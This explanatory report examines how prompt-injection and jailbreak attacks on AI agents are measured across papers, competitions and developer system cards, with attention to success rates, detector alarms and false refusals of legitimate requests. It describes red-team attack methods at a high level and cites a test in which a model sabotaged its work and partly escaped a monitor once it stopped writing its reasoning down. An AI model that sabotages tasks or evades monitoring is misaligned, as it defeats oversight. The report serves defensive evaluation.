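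Narisetty and colleagues first ran the protocol on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the permissions and can widen them during a task. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and was tested on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
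|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack, but the adaptive result is much weaker evidence. An attacker who knows the defence could always fall back on the standard attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse overall is probably a bad attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect this too. They wrote their text to persuade the model that writes the permissions, which may have made it less persuasive to the agent. The study did not run the same text against an undefended agent, which would have helped settle the question.

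Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer user tasks. There is no figure for approval requests in the first run. The ASR varied little between runs, but all three used the same few tasks, so the small variation is not evidence of how Progent would do on others.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that "adaptive" can also mean two things. Machine-learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who keeps refining the attack against the target. Narisetty and colleagues tested only the first kind, with one handwritten template that they did not revise after failures. Nasr and colleagues used a search that revised its attacks hundreds of times. Comparing the 2.6% for Progent with the 90% for some detectors therefore can't show how much safer Progent is,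 even though both papers call their attacks adaptive.

### Competitions without detectors

In a competition, people adapt the attacks and choose where to spend their effort, which can make the success rate per submission very misleading. In the competition held by Nasr and colleagues, participants attacked the same scenario with and without the PromptGuard detector, and did not know whether a defence was active. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the detector and 23.8% with it. The rate was higher with the detector for five of the six models. A filter that only blocks text is very unlikely to make the same attacks work more often. It is more likely that different people submitted different attacks, or that some participants kept resubmitting variations on a text that worked.

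The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, was larger. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer screen. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions, the two rates mentioned earlier.

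The two rates differ so much because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. The 12.8% rate covers only the attempts they submitted, presumably the ones that looked promising. The 3.2% rate also includes the 203,954 attempts that nobody submitted and counts them all as failures. Some of those may have worked, so 3.2% could be slightly too low as a rate for all attempts, but it is still the better figure to compare with a test that judges every attempt.

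An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and gave an answer that hid it. But seven scenarios used only the judge that checked actions, and two used only the judge that checked answers. In those seven, an attack could count even if the agent openly told the user about the harmful action. The overall ASR is therefore not purely a rate of concealed attacks.

The concealment rule also affects how models compare. About 16% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the check on actions, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the answer, for an overall ASR of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the attacks that passed the first check also passed the second, and the overall ASR was 0.5%. Gemini's ASR is 17 times Claude's with the concealment rule, but these figures suggest it would be about eight times Claude's without it.

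A model with a low ASR can still be broken in many scenarios if attackers make enough attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack worked in all 37.

The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters and guardrails. The results therefore describe the models, not the products that contain them, and can't show which attacks would have been detected.

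*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a bigger competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which the same company, Gray Swan AI, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Only about 3.4% of the attempts (more than 62,000) succeeded, but participants got every model to show every target behaviour, such as leaking private data or making a forbidden purchase, so the paper reports a "behavior ASR" of 100%.

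The same paper gives an average ASR of 12.7%. It defines the overall ASR as successes divided by user sessions, and a session can contain several messages. Counting by session, or the way the average weights different models and behaviours, may explain why this figure is so much higher than 3.4%. The average combines two very different rates, 5.7% for attacks typed by the user and 27.1% for indirect injections.

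The 2025 competition had no general concealment rule, included attacks by the user, and tested different models in different scenarios from the later one. The drop from 3.4% to 3.2% between the two therefore does not establish that agents had become slightly safer.

The organisers of the 2025 challenge collected 4,700 of its successful attacks into a benchmark. A single attack worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough to reach nearly 100% on most models. These rates are far above the competition's 3.4% because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded. They better indicate what an attacker with a library of proven attacks could do, whereas the competition's rate includes many attempts by beginners.

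### A competition that recorded alarms

LLMail-Inject, the competition run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, comes closest to reporting everything a defender needs to know. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message to an address the organisers had chosen. The organisers recorded whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether a detector flagged it, whether the assistant called its email tool, and whether the recipient and content were correct. They let the assistant process flagged emails too, which shows what those attacks would have done without the detector.

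The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. The assistant retrieved about 362,000 of them. The published counts fill in the four outcomes, here in thousands and rounded:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack completed | 21.4 | 3.0 | 24.4 |
| Attack not completed | 161.6 | 177.0 | 338.6 |
| Total | 183 | 180 | 363 |

The attack succeeded in 6.7% of cases, counting those the detectors flagged, and the detectors flagged about 50% of all cases. A reader with only these two rates might multiply 6.7% by the unflagged half and estimate an undetected success rate of about 3.3%, roughly four times the measured rate of 0.8%. The estimate is too high because the detectors flagged 88% of the successful attacks.

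Flagged emails made the assistant call its tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which changes that help an attack avoid detection make it less effective. That is plausible, but the gap has other possible explanations. Some participants sent harmless emails to learn how the defences worked. Some levels had no detector and instead used spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Every email on those levels counts as unflagged, and spotlighting was meant to prevent the tool call. Because the 50% flag rate includes those levels, the real detectors probably flagged more than half of the emails they checked.

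The totals also combine different detectors, models and levels. To compare detectors, the organisers later ran each one on the 25,323 unique emails from the main phase that had triggered the tool. They measured false alarms separately, on 1,000 real business emails from Enron. The table also shows the average number of submissions a team made before its first success against each detector.

| Detector | Tool-triggering attacks flagged | Enron emails flagged | Submissions before first success |
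|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 0.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 76.1% | 4.0% | 159 (all TaskTracker versions) |
| Language model as detector | 99.4% | 5.0% | 506 |

The Microsoft text classifier examines only the email's wording, while TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads the email. Each of these two detectors may have used one threshold on attacks and another on Enron emails, so its two rates may not belong to the same operating point.

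The language model detected nearly every attack and delayed attackers the longest, but it also flagged one in 20 ordinary emails. If one email in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. A company might still accept this if an alarm only triggered a second automatic check, but no security team could investigate every alarm.

The averages for effort are rough. For the text classifier, the average was 89 submissions with a standard deviation of 426, so a few very persistent teams must have raised the average a lot. The averages also exclude teams that never succeeded, which makes the hardest defences look easier to beat than they were. Reporting the median and the number of teams that gave up would be more informative.

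Abdelnabi and colleagues also report a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it. They prefer it to the ASR for comparing levels, because a team that sends hundreds of failed emails on one level lowers that level's ASR even though the level is no harder. On the level where the attacker had to extract a financial figure from GPT-4o mini, the team success rate was 60% with the text classifier, 32% with the language model as detector and 17% with all the defences combined. The team success rate still depends on which teams attempted a level, but the defences ranked similarly when the analysis included only teams that had solved several levels.

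In a second phase with stronger defences, nobody beat GPT-4o mini when all of them were active. The organisers had changed several defences at once and the phase drew fewer participants, so it is unclear which change helped most. Combining the defences also causes more false alarms. In the Enron test, 10% of emails set off at least one of the main phase's detectors.

Failed attempts carried no penalty in this competition, and participants learned after each one whether a detector had flagged it. A real company could have blocked many of these teams long before their 500th email. The records include team names and times, so researchers could estimate how many attackers would have succeeded before their first or tenth alarm. Abdelnabi and colleagues do not report this estimate.

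The competition's attacks were also replayed on models that had not been in it. One of these was Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist injections. The replayed attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 32% against it. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the same model had an ASR of 5% against AgentDojo's fixed attack and 96% against the adaptive search. A buyer who saw only one of these three figures could judge the model's security very differently depending on which one it was.

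### One attack counted many times

A large number of successful attacks can come from a small number of weaknesses. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. The tester then sends one of the successful attacks 100 more times, and it works 60 times. The ASR is now 80 out of 1,100, or 7.3%, although the tester hasn't found a new weakness.

Dziemian and colleagues removed repeated attacks before calculating their results, but only when the text, model and scenario were all identical. When they later looked for near-copies in a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, they found a group of 63, all written by one participant, that differed only slightly and worked in 21 scenarios on nine models.

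Developers often collect successful attacks and train a model to resist them, so a larger collection should presumably produce a safer model. He and colleagues tested this with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

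They then trained the model on each collection and attacked it in three new ways. When trained with reinforcement learning, the version that used PISmith's larger collection had an ASR of 47.5% under the most successful new attack, compared with 27.5% for the other version. Across two models and two training methods, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four cases.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test had only 40 tasks, so these percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. In each of the other three comparisons, the results differ by just one or two tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers had picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The study is good evidence that more successes don't guarantee a better defence, but not that they usually make the defence worse.

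He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few techniques. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so rephrasing the same idea can satisfy them. To identify the underlying techniques, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They combined similar descriptions into a list of techniques, and another model graded how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. If a tool keeps finding new techniques that matter, this score should rise as the tool's own collection of successful attacks grows.

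RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine stages, even though the tool kept adding successful attacks. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It earns an extra reward for attacks that its current list of techniques explains poorly. These scores depend on language models' judgements and a single outside collection, so they are better for comparing the tools than for counting how many techniques exist.

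LLMail-Inject shows that removing duplicates can also discard useful data. Its 461,640 submissions contain only 208,095 different texts, partly because participants tried the same email on several levels. Those repeats help compare defences because they show when a text beats one detector but fails against another. Repeats on the same target show how reliably an attack works. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once in their competition, and many of the successful attacks failed when repeated.

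The right count therefore depends on the question. To estimate how reliable an attack is, a tester should repeat it and report the share of runs that succeed. Estimating how many weaknesses a system has requires grouping successes by technique and counting each group once. *AutoPI* (2026) does something similar by reporting unique vulnerabilities alongside the ASR, and describes a case where one attack method found 24, less than a third as many as another. Alarms should also be grouped by technique. If 900 of 1,000 successful attacks are copies of one text that a detector recognises, the detector can flag 90% of successes and still miss every other technique.

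## What developers report about their own systems

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, risks and safety test results. Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, such as comparing a product with its safeguards on and off, and only they see how people attack it in daily use. But each company chooses its own tests and how to report the results.

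### The published figures side by side

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives separate attack success rates (ASRs) by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguard setting. Digital Applied (2026) took a figure for coding agents from the card for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Cross (2026) relays two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, and OpenAI gives one for GPT-6 Astra. A dash in the table means the quoted result doesn't include that detail.

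| System | Attack | Attempts | Safeguards | Adaptive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Prompt injection | 1 | Off | – | 17.8% succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Prompt injection | 200 | Off | – | 78.6% succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Prompt injection | 200 | On | – | 57.1% succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Prompt injection | 200 | Off | – | 0% succeed |
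| Claude Fable 5, coding | Prompt injection | 200 per scenario | – | Yes | 0.41% succeed |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | – | – | – | 99.99% robust |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | – | – | – | 97.13% robust |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking help with hacking | – | Model's own refusals | – | 91.5% refused |

The table has no column for alarms or false alarms, because none of these results includes them.

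The result for Astra measures only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses offline detection and classifiers that check traffic. A classifier might have stopped some of the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse, and some of the answers may have been useless to an attacker. The figure is more informative as a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59% of requests in the same tests. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%.

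A model can also refuse more attacks because it refuses more requests of every kind. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A security team that does legitimate hacking work can't judge Astra's 91.5% without also knowing the share of legitimate requests refused.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports coverage and adversarial robustness separately, with results for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm under each. Coverage presumably means how much of the harmful material the safeguards catch when nobody is trying to get around them. A detector can do well on that and still fail against a determined attacker, so it makes sense to separate them. Google also assesses how severe a jailbreak is, which a plain attack success rate doesn't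 measure.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Readers need to check which configuration each test used. For the earlier version 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos had the lowest score yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, and applied its findings on agent security to Fable "by extension". This is reasonable for the model's own resistance, but it doesn't account for the attacks that Fable's additional safeguards stop or the legitimate work they interrupt.

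Results from different cards by one company can be just as hard to compare. Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 0% in coding, the later Opus 4.8 had 2.09%, and Fable 5 had 0.41%. Either Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6 or the test became harder. Anthropic does change its tests. For example, it assessed Sonnet 5's resistance to injection partly with a new benchmark. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is more reliable because both figures come from the Fable 5 card.

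### Robustness scores

According to Cross, OpenAI reported its two scores for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. The direct test concerns the instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. An attacker in the conversation tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as those from the company that built the product.

The two scores imply failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 2.87% on indirect attacks, so the model failed hundreds of times as often on indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates for attacks in the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and external content. The direct score is therefore of little use to a company choosing a model for an agent.

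These results don't show that Claude is seven times safer than Sol, even though subtracting Sol's 97.13% from 100% leaves 2.87%, which is seven times Fable 5's 0.41%. The comparison fails both of the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set, because there is no reason to think that the two tests estimate the same thing. Anthropic's attacks adapted to the model. If OpenAI's were a fixed list, Sol might do far worse against an attacker who revises each text. Differences in scoring could instead make Sol look worse by comparison, since a robustness test may count any sign of obedience as a failure, while an ASR may require the agent to complete a harmful action.

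The number of attempts allowed could alone account for a large difference. If 2.87% is Sol's failure rate on a single try, the rate after 100 tries could be anywhere from 2.87%, if the same few attacks always work, to about 95%, if every try has the same independent chance of working.

### Success by number of attempts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is an early example of reporting attack success by the number of attempts the attacker gets. The success rate for prompt injection was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A reader who saw only the one-attempt figure would probably consider the model fairly secure.

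If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, whatever the target, 38% of targets would fall within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates after ten and a hundred attempts are lower, most likely because some targets were much harder than others. More than a third of the targets survived all hundred attempts, and a defender would want to know what those had in common.

Attack success against Opus 4.6 also levels off with repeated attempts when the model operates a screen. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt on every target had that same chance, attackers would compromise nearly all targets within 25 attempts, but about a fifth remained uncompromised after 200.

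The safeguards reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The smallest test that could produce both percentages has 14 scenarios, with attacks succeeding in 11 without the safeguards and 8 with them. If the test was that small, the improvement is a difference of three scenarios, which could easily be chance. A larger test could give the same percentages, so the number of scenarios should appear next to them.

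The 0.41% for Fable 5 could be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios, since the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. It is probably a share of attempts, because a single broken scenario would amount to 0.41% only in a test with more than 240 scenarios. In that case, the attacker succeeded an average of 0.82 times per scenario. Those successes could all fall in fewer than one scenario in 200, if every attempt there worked, which would leave the developer with a single weakness to fix. They could also be spread over as many as 82% of scenarios, with one success in each, which would mean that a patient attacker usually succeeds.

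### Classifiers, refusals and computing costs

Anthropic has published more complete results for its constitutional classifiers, separate models that guard against jailbreaks by checking user requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

In the first paper, from early 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. That 4.4% is also the undetected success rate, because the classifiers block what they flag. With the classifiers, the share of requests refused in a sample of real traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

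If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and the classifiers stop about 95% of those that would have worked while refusing an extra 0.38% of requests, a buyer's system would refuse roughly four harmless requests for each attack it stops. That may be a reasonable trade-off for keeping weapons advice from the public, but it would be a poor one for preventing rude jokes.

The same paper's better-known result comes from an early prototype of the system. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking it, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The 0.38 points were measured on a different version, so quoting the two figures together wrongly implies that they describe the same system.

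In a January 2026 paper, Anthropic's researchers described a newer design, in which a first check that uses little computation passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. The design refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. It needed one-fortieth of the computation of another classifier in the paper, but that classifier was not the 2025 system, so the reduction can't be applied to the earlier 23.7%.

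Fable 5 shows how quickly such figures go out of date once a product is on sale. When its safeguards detect a risky topic, they pass the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. By 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a new classifier was blocking, "in over 99% of cases", the one jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. In August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

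These three figures can't be combined, because Anthropic changed the safeguards between them, but each is useful on its own. The 5% includes both correct and mistaken triggers. If the true trigger rate was close to 5% and one session in 1,000 involved real misuse, the safeguards would have been right in at most 2% of the sessions where they acted. Each mistake did little harm, since the user still got an answer from a strong model.

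The 99% detection rate is for an attack Anthropic already knew about, so it indicates little about the next one. If the change let no real misuse through, at least 85% of the earlier biology blocks must have been false alarms. If it did let some through, the 85% figure doesn't show how much. Anthropic kept its restrictions on work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology, so researchers with harmless aims in those fields may still run into them.

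Reco, an outside security vendor, ran the same attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly identical safety scores, but the two responded very differently. Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, while Opus did so 1% of the time and usually explained what it had found suspicious. Both behaviors protect the victim, but an operator may mistake an empty response for a technical fault, while an explanation makes it easier to find and remove the planted text.

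### The time and money an attacker needs

Abdelnabi and colleagues argued for reporting how much effort an attack takes, and government testers have measured that effort in expert time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second.

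That is roughly a fortyfold increase, which is easier to understand than a fall in ASR from one small percentage to another. But the measurement is fragile because it depends on which experts took part, what they already knew about the model and what access they had. Someone who has broken one of a company's models may break the next one faster. The 7 hours also covers only the time to discover a jailbreak, and other people would need only minutes to use it if the discoverer published it.

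Total hours without a success are weaker evidence of security than they seem. Many people of varying skill spent the 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype, and a hundred beginners working 30 hours each may never find what one specialist finds in a week. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Dividing the hours by the successes gives about 900 hours each, but those four people certainly worked far less than that.

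For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI calculated what an attacker would have to pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area. Its researchers built a toolkit that automatically recombines known attacks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against a range of models. The cost to an attacker using the toolkit varied more than a hundredfold between models. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

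A price has clear advantages over an ASR because it already includes the number of attempts, and a defender can compare it with what an attack would be worth to a criminal. But the price applies only to this toolkit, and a person with one new idea might pay far less. The three-quarters rule also excludes a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests, even though many attackers would be satisfied with it.

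Measuring an attack in hours or dollars leaves out what happens when a company notices the attacker. OpenAI treats accounts it rates as higher risk more conservatively, and has trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for those users. Attacking such a product could therefore take much more time or money than a laboratory test suggests. Astra also has no single ASR or false-positive rate, since both depend on how OpenAI has classified the user.

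### Evidence from live use

Tests can't measure how often real attacks happen or how many of them a company notices. The best evidence would be the number of alarms, the number of attacks that staff confirmed, and the time between an attack and its discovery. Little information on these is public, and it is mostly general statements.

After a researcher claimed to have got dangerous material out of Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

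Fable 5 hands risky requests to Opus 4.8, so a tester may believe they have broken Fable 5 when the answer came from Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek's report doesn't establish that this happened in this case, but any test of the public product needs to record which model answered.

Anthropic's review of usage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company will mainly find the attacks that its monitoring can recognise. An attack that gets past the classifiers may also get past the reviewers' tools. To interpret a review that found nothing, a reader would need to know how many conversations Anthropic examined, how it chose them, and how many deliberately planted jailbreaks the same method finds.

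Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. Staff can search these records to investigate an attack that raised no alarm at the time. The requirement reduces customers' privacy, and those with strict rules on confidential data may not be able to use the model at all.

Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes what users see when Gemini detects suspicious content, for instance in an email it has been asked to summarise. Gemini shows a warning, and it may ignore the content or decline to answer. The warning helps against covert attacks because the user doesn't have to work out from the agent's answer that something is wrong. It also lets the user notice a false alarm, such as when the blocked email is an ordinary newsletter. Google must know how often these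 warnings appear, but without that number and a check on a sample of the warnings, outsiders can't tell whether users learn to ignore them.

Google also searches for new injection attacks against its office products through internal and external programmes, including teams that simulate real attackers. This is a good way to find weaknesses early, but the number of attacks found depends on how hard people look, so it can't be used to estimate how often criminals attempt such attacks.

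Estimates of damage have the opposite weakness. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. Many missed injections never become breaches, so using this figure as the cost of a missed attack in Ulvila and Gaffney's formula would overstate the loss and make almost any detector look worth buying. Cross also mentions EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an injection extract data without any action by the user. Users could hardly have reported such an attack, so only the operator's own monitoring would have revealed it.

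User complaints could provide a check on false alarms that doesn't depend on the company's own labels. They would still understate the problem, because someone whose question goes to a slightly weaker model may not bother to appeal, and someone who gets an empty response may just try again.

### What companies keep to themselves

Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, because an attacker who knows a detector's threshold, or has a copy of the attacks that worked, can prepare with much less effort. Anthropic has a policy on what it may remove from public documents, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the scope of its redactions. The case for secrecy is much weaker for summary figures. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a test had 14 scenarios, or that a classifier wrongly stopped one harmless session in 200.

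Commercial motives probably matter as well, since a high ASR can bring bad publicity even when the test was unusually hard. A company that publishes its results at 200 attempts can look worse than a rival that publishes only a robustness score. Some companies add results later, as OpenAI did when it added injection figures for GPT-5.6 to an already published system card, so anyone comparing cards should note the date of the version they used.

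Developers can measure undetected success, since Anthropic has done so for a different threat. The Fable 5 card includes a test in which the model tries to sabotage its assigned work while another system monitors it. According to Digital Applied, none of the sabotage went undetected when the monitor could read the model's written reasoning, but 9.2% did when the model stopped writing its reasoning down. The result covers both success and detection, and shows that detection depended on the written reasoning. The same kind of test on a hijacked agent would give buyers the rate of undetected attack success, which they now lack.

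Anthropic also evaluates its monitoring of how its own staff use its models. The *Risk Report* distinguishes monitoring that examines activity afterwards from measures that block an action before it happens. This distinction matters just as much to customers.

Until companies publish more, outsiders have to rely on their own tests. For *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor attacked models from several developers while the models did long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and used fixed rules to decide whether an attack had worked. PromptArmor describes this as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a score of 0% on another benchmark would indicate very little about Carbon's security. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in high success rates, just as developers have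 an interest in low ones. An outside test can correct a developer's ASR, but it can't show what alarms the developer's staff saw while the test was running.

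## Proposals for reporting success and detection together

Several research groups have recommended ways to make attack tests comparable, and government bodies have begun to publish guidance on evaluating AI. Most of this advice is about measuring attack success, and a tester could follow nearly all of it without counting the attacks that succeed undetected.

### What researchers recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers first define the quantity they are measuring, for example with the probabilistic threat model described earlier, and check that comparing two such quantities would support the claim they want to make. The group found that published definitions of the attack success rate (ASR) are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation.

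*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that a report should specify whether success means breaking a policy, not refusing, giving useful help or completing a task, and whether the success rate counts answers or requests. One definition may not suit every harm, because instructions for a dangerous activity may have to be correct to do damage, while a harassing message does damage as soon as someone reads it.

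The report should also explain how it averages results. Suppose 90 requests in one category have an ASR of 10% and 10 requests in another have an ASR of 90%. The average over requests is 18%, and the average over categories is 50%.

Both papers recommend that testers examine the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking that it would be undesirable for a model to comply with each request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that testers should publish the requests, how they selected them and the policy used to classify them as harmful.

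Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method, and correcting the ASR statistically where those errors differ a lot. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that the judge giving the final verdict be different from the one that guided the attack. It also recommends running the judge twice on the same saved answers, and again after changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as new formatting.

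That last check is easy to overlook. In a side experiment in the same paper, three models graded the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered the average grade by 0.44, 0.86 or 1.95 points, depending on the model. The experiment included no harmful requests, so it doesn't measure errors in jailbreak tests, but a judge of harm could easily have a similar weakness.

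The two papers also agree that an attack needs a fair baseline. If an attack gets five answers per request, the tester should send the unchanged request both once and five times, and save the result for each request to show where the attack made a difference. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N, which randomly alters the request on each try, as a stronger baseline. Attacks that get the same number of answers can still differ in effort, because some also use helper models or long calculations. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends recording these too, along with the number of separate searches and the stopping rule.

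For detectors, the most practical advice comes from Liu in *Passing the Test You Trained On*:

- Measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, and convert them into blocked tasks.
- Report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate (FPR).
- Check whether the detector's training data overlaps with the benchmark.
- Prefer a detector trained on inputs like those it will screen.

The last of these is more advice for buyers than a rule for reports. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw similarly recommends choosing the operating point to fit a stated limit on false positives. Shaw tested a model that reviewed each tool call and found that it blocked 6% of legitimate calls at its default setting. Shaw argues that comparing such reviewers at their default settings mainly compares where someone happened to set the threshold.

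Detailed records make many later corrections possible. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the data from earlier studies was too coarse to re-analyse. Shaw's program saves every run with the model, defence, software versions, date and a digital fingerprint of the test set, which lets a reader confirm that two runs used the same scenarios. It also records each blocked tool call, so a reader can distinguish an attack that the defence stopped from one the agent never attempted.

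Each of these records includes both the verdict on the attack and the defence's decisions, which is nearly everything needed for joint counts. Like most researchers, Shaw still publishes attack success and false rejections as separate rates.

### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published a draft guide, which it described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, although CAISI expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends documenting what a test is meant to measure, giving confidence intervals or standard errors, and not generalising beyond the test's scope. Following this advice would improve many papers on attacks, but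 it is about benchmarks in general and would not lead a tester to count alarms.

NIST has also published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, on the statistics of benchmarks, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft framework for testing AI systems of all kinds. The framework has four stages that each organisation uses to design an assessment around its own goals. This flexibility is useful inside a company, but two companies could both follow the framework and publish figures that nobody can compare.

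A shared vocabulary would help more with comparison. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on AI agents by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Testers could use its terms to describe a threat model.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and using the same grading criteria for every system even where the prompts have to differ. However, it does not cover red-team tests of safeguards, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, which matter most here.

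The same guide cites a stricter rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. A careful test that reported only an ASR could probably meet all three requirements.

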